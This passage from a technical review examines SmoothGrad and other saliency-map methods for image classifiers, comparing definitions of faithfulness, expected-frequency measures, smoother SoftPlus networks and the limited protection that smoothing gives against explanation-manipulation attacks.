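Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid removing pixels altogether. They compare a smoothed map with the model's own gradient, and begin by measuring how fine-grained each map is. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. If S(ω) is the share of a map's power at frequency ω, its expected frequency is

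EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

For example, a map with half its power at frequency 2 and half at frequency 10 has an expected frequency of 6. Removing the finer pattern lowers it to 2. The researchers use expected frequency to measure complexity, since grainy maps are harder to read. They first convert the scores to ranks, so a map's overall brightness has no effect.

For faithfulness, they define an explanation gap between the model f and the surrogate f̃ whose gradient the method displays:

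∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx, taken over the data

The plain gradient has no surrogate, so its gap is zero by definition. For most other methods, nobody can write down the surrogate, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap. The table shows their results for SmoothGrad, averaged over 1,000 images and multiplied by 10,000.

| Network | EF of gradient | EF of SmoothGrad | Reduction |
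|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network, Imagenette | 0.390 | 0.286 | 27% |
| Same design, smoother activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.263 | 0.247 | 6% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.222 | 0.221 | under 1% |

By this measure, SmoothGrad differs substantially from the gradient for the small ReLU network but hardly at all for the vision transformer, so the size of the trade-off depends heavily on the network.

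Part of the dispute depends on how faithfulness is defined. If it means matching the gradient at the image, any change to the gradient makes the map less faithful, even one that better predicts the effect of larger changes to the image. In the ripple example, smoothing with noise of 0.1 lowers the map's value from 10 to 4.4. This moves it away from the gradient but makes its prediction for the larger step much more accurate.

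The stand-in is weaker than the definition because expected frequency measures how fine the patterns in a map are, but not where they lie. Suppose a map is shifted sideways, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the other, until the highlights move from the dog to the wall. The expected frequency stays the same, so the measured gap is zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but a user would call the shifted map wrong. For SmoothGrad, they could have calculated the gap directly, because its surrogate is known and its map is the surrogate's gradient.

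### Training a smoother network instead

Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the graininess of gradient maps is not noise. It reflects sharp transitions in the network, many of which come from the corner in the ReLU. They prove a version of this claim under simplifying assumptions and test it by replacing ReLU with a rounded function called SoftPlus:

ln(1 + e^(βz))/β

As β increases, the activation function bends more sharply, until it is almost exactly a ReLU. With β = 0.9, a unit with an input of zero outputs 0.77 instead of 0. The researchers trained networks with different values of β on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten random starts for each dataset. On every dataset, the expected frequency of the gradient rose with β on average.

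On Imagenette, the plain gradient of the network with β = 0.9 had an expected frequency of 0.202 without using a surrogate, well below SmoothGrad's 0.286 on the ReLU network. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) supports the general approach for other explanation methods. It proves a lower bound on how reliably a method gives similar explanations to similar inputs, and the bound depends on the model's smoothness.

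This approach harms the classifier rather than the map, much as adversarial training does. The smoother networks learned more slowly, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training every network at a fixed accuracy: 80 percent on Fashion-MNIST, 70 percent on CIFAR-10 and 60 percent on Imagenette. This keeps the comparison between activations fair but limits it to mediocre classifiers. When they instead trained until the learning curves leveled off, the smoother networks were less accurate. They conclude that their approach gives smoother explanations without compromising faithfulness, which is true of the map but omits the classifier's loss of accuracy.

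### A proven trade-off and its scope

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, reach a similar view with a different argument. They prove that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model, so a stable model gives stable explanations without smoothing. For an unstable model, averaging over nearby inputs makes the explanations more stable but may also make them less faithful. They argue that this trade-off exists for any model, prove it for SmoothGrad, and report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

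A proof that smoothing can make a map less faithful does not contradict the theorem by Yeh and colleagues, which gives conditions under which smoothing lowers infidelity. In the ripple example, smoothing can make the map more or less faithful, depending on the noise and the size of the step.

### Attacks that smoothing does not stop

If smoothing makes a map somewhat less faithful, users should at least get reliable stability in return. *On Smoothed Explanations* (Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2022) found that smoothing protects maps mainly against additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel value. Attacks that combined additive and non-additive changes could still manipulate the smoothed maps. The paper examined methods that smooth the map and methods that smooth the model's decision surface, and found that smoothed explanations were better than the plain gradient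 in some settings and worse in others.

The limitation makes sense given how researchers define stability. Max-sensitivity and the certificates for smoothed maps both cover only images whose pixel values are close to the original's, but an image can look almost the same without meeting that condition. For example, moving the border between a black area and a white one by a single pixel changes every pixel along it by the full range of brightness, ten times the limit of 0.1 that Yeh and colleagues used. Some change in the map is legitimate if the object has moved, but an attacker can aim for a much larger change.

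### Which conflicts remain

In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed definitions of the properties of explanations and found that different papers use the same term for different quantities. Studies of SmoothGrad, for example, define faithfulness in different ways.

| Study | What counts as faithful | Amount of smoothing | Effect of smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
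| Yeh and colleagues | Predicting the effect of large perturbations | Up to 0.2 per pixel value | Better or unchanged |
| Yeh and colleagues | The same, on MNIST | From 0.1 to 2.0 | Better at first, then gradually worse |
| Hooker and colleagues | Ranking first the pixels that a new network needs | 15 noisy copies | Worse for the gradient, much better if squared |
| Mehrpanah and colleagues | Matching the model's own gradient | One setting per network | Worse, by an amount that varies with the network |

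The findings of Yeh and colleagues and Mehrpanah and colleagues are mostly compatible, because the same smoothed map can predict large changes better and still be further from the gradient. The rise in infidelity under heavy smoothing is also compatible with the claim by Yeh and colleagues, which was about modest smoothing.

The ROAR result is harder to reconcile with the infidelity scores, since both tests remove sizable parts of the image. Yeh and colleagues tested gradient times input on photographs, while Hooker and colleagues tested the plain gradient. This difference may explain the gradient's poor result, but not why SmoothGrad also worsened Integrated Gradients, which already estimates contributions. The signs, the retraining and the preference for blurry maps could each explain the remaining disagreement. A direct comparison would score the same maps on both tests, with and without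 signs, at several noise levels.

The last disagreement is about what an explanation should include. A classifier's response to patterns too faint for people to see is part of how it works, and an attacker can use such patterns to change its answer. Someone checking for that weakness should look at the plain gradient, even if it is grainy. But averaging out the gradient's small fluctuations is reasonable for someone who wants to know which visible parts of a photograph raised the score, provided the added noise is no stronger than the changes they care about.
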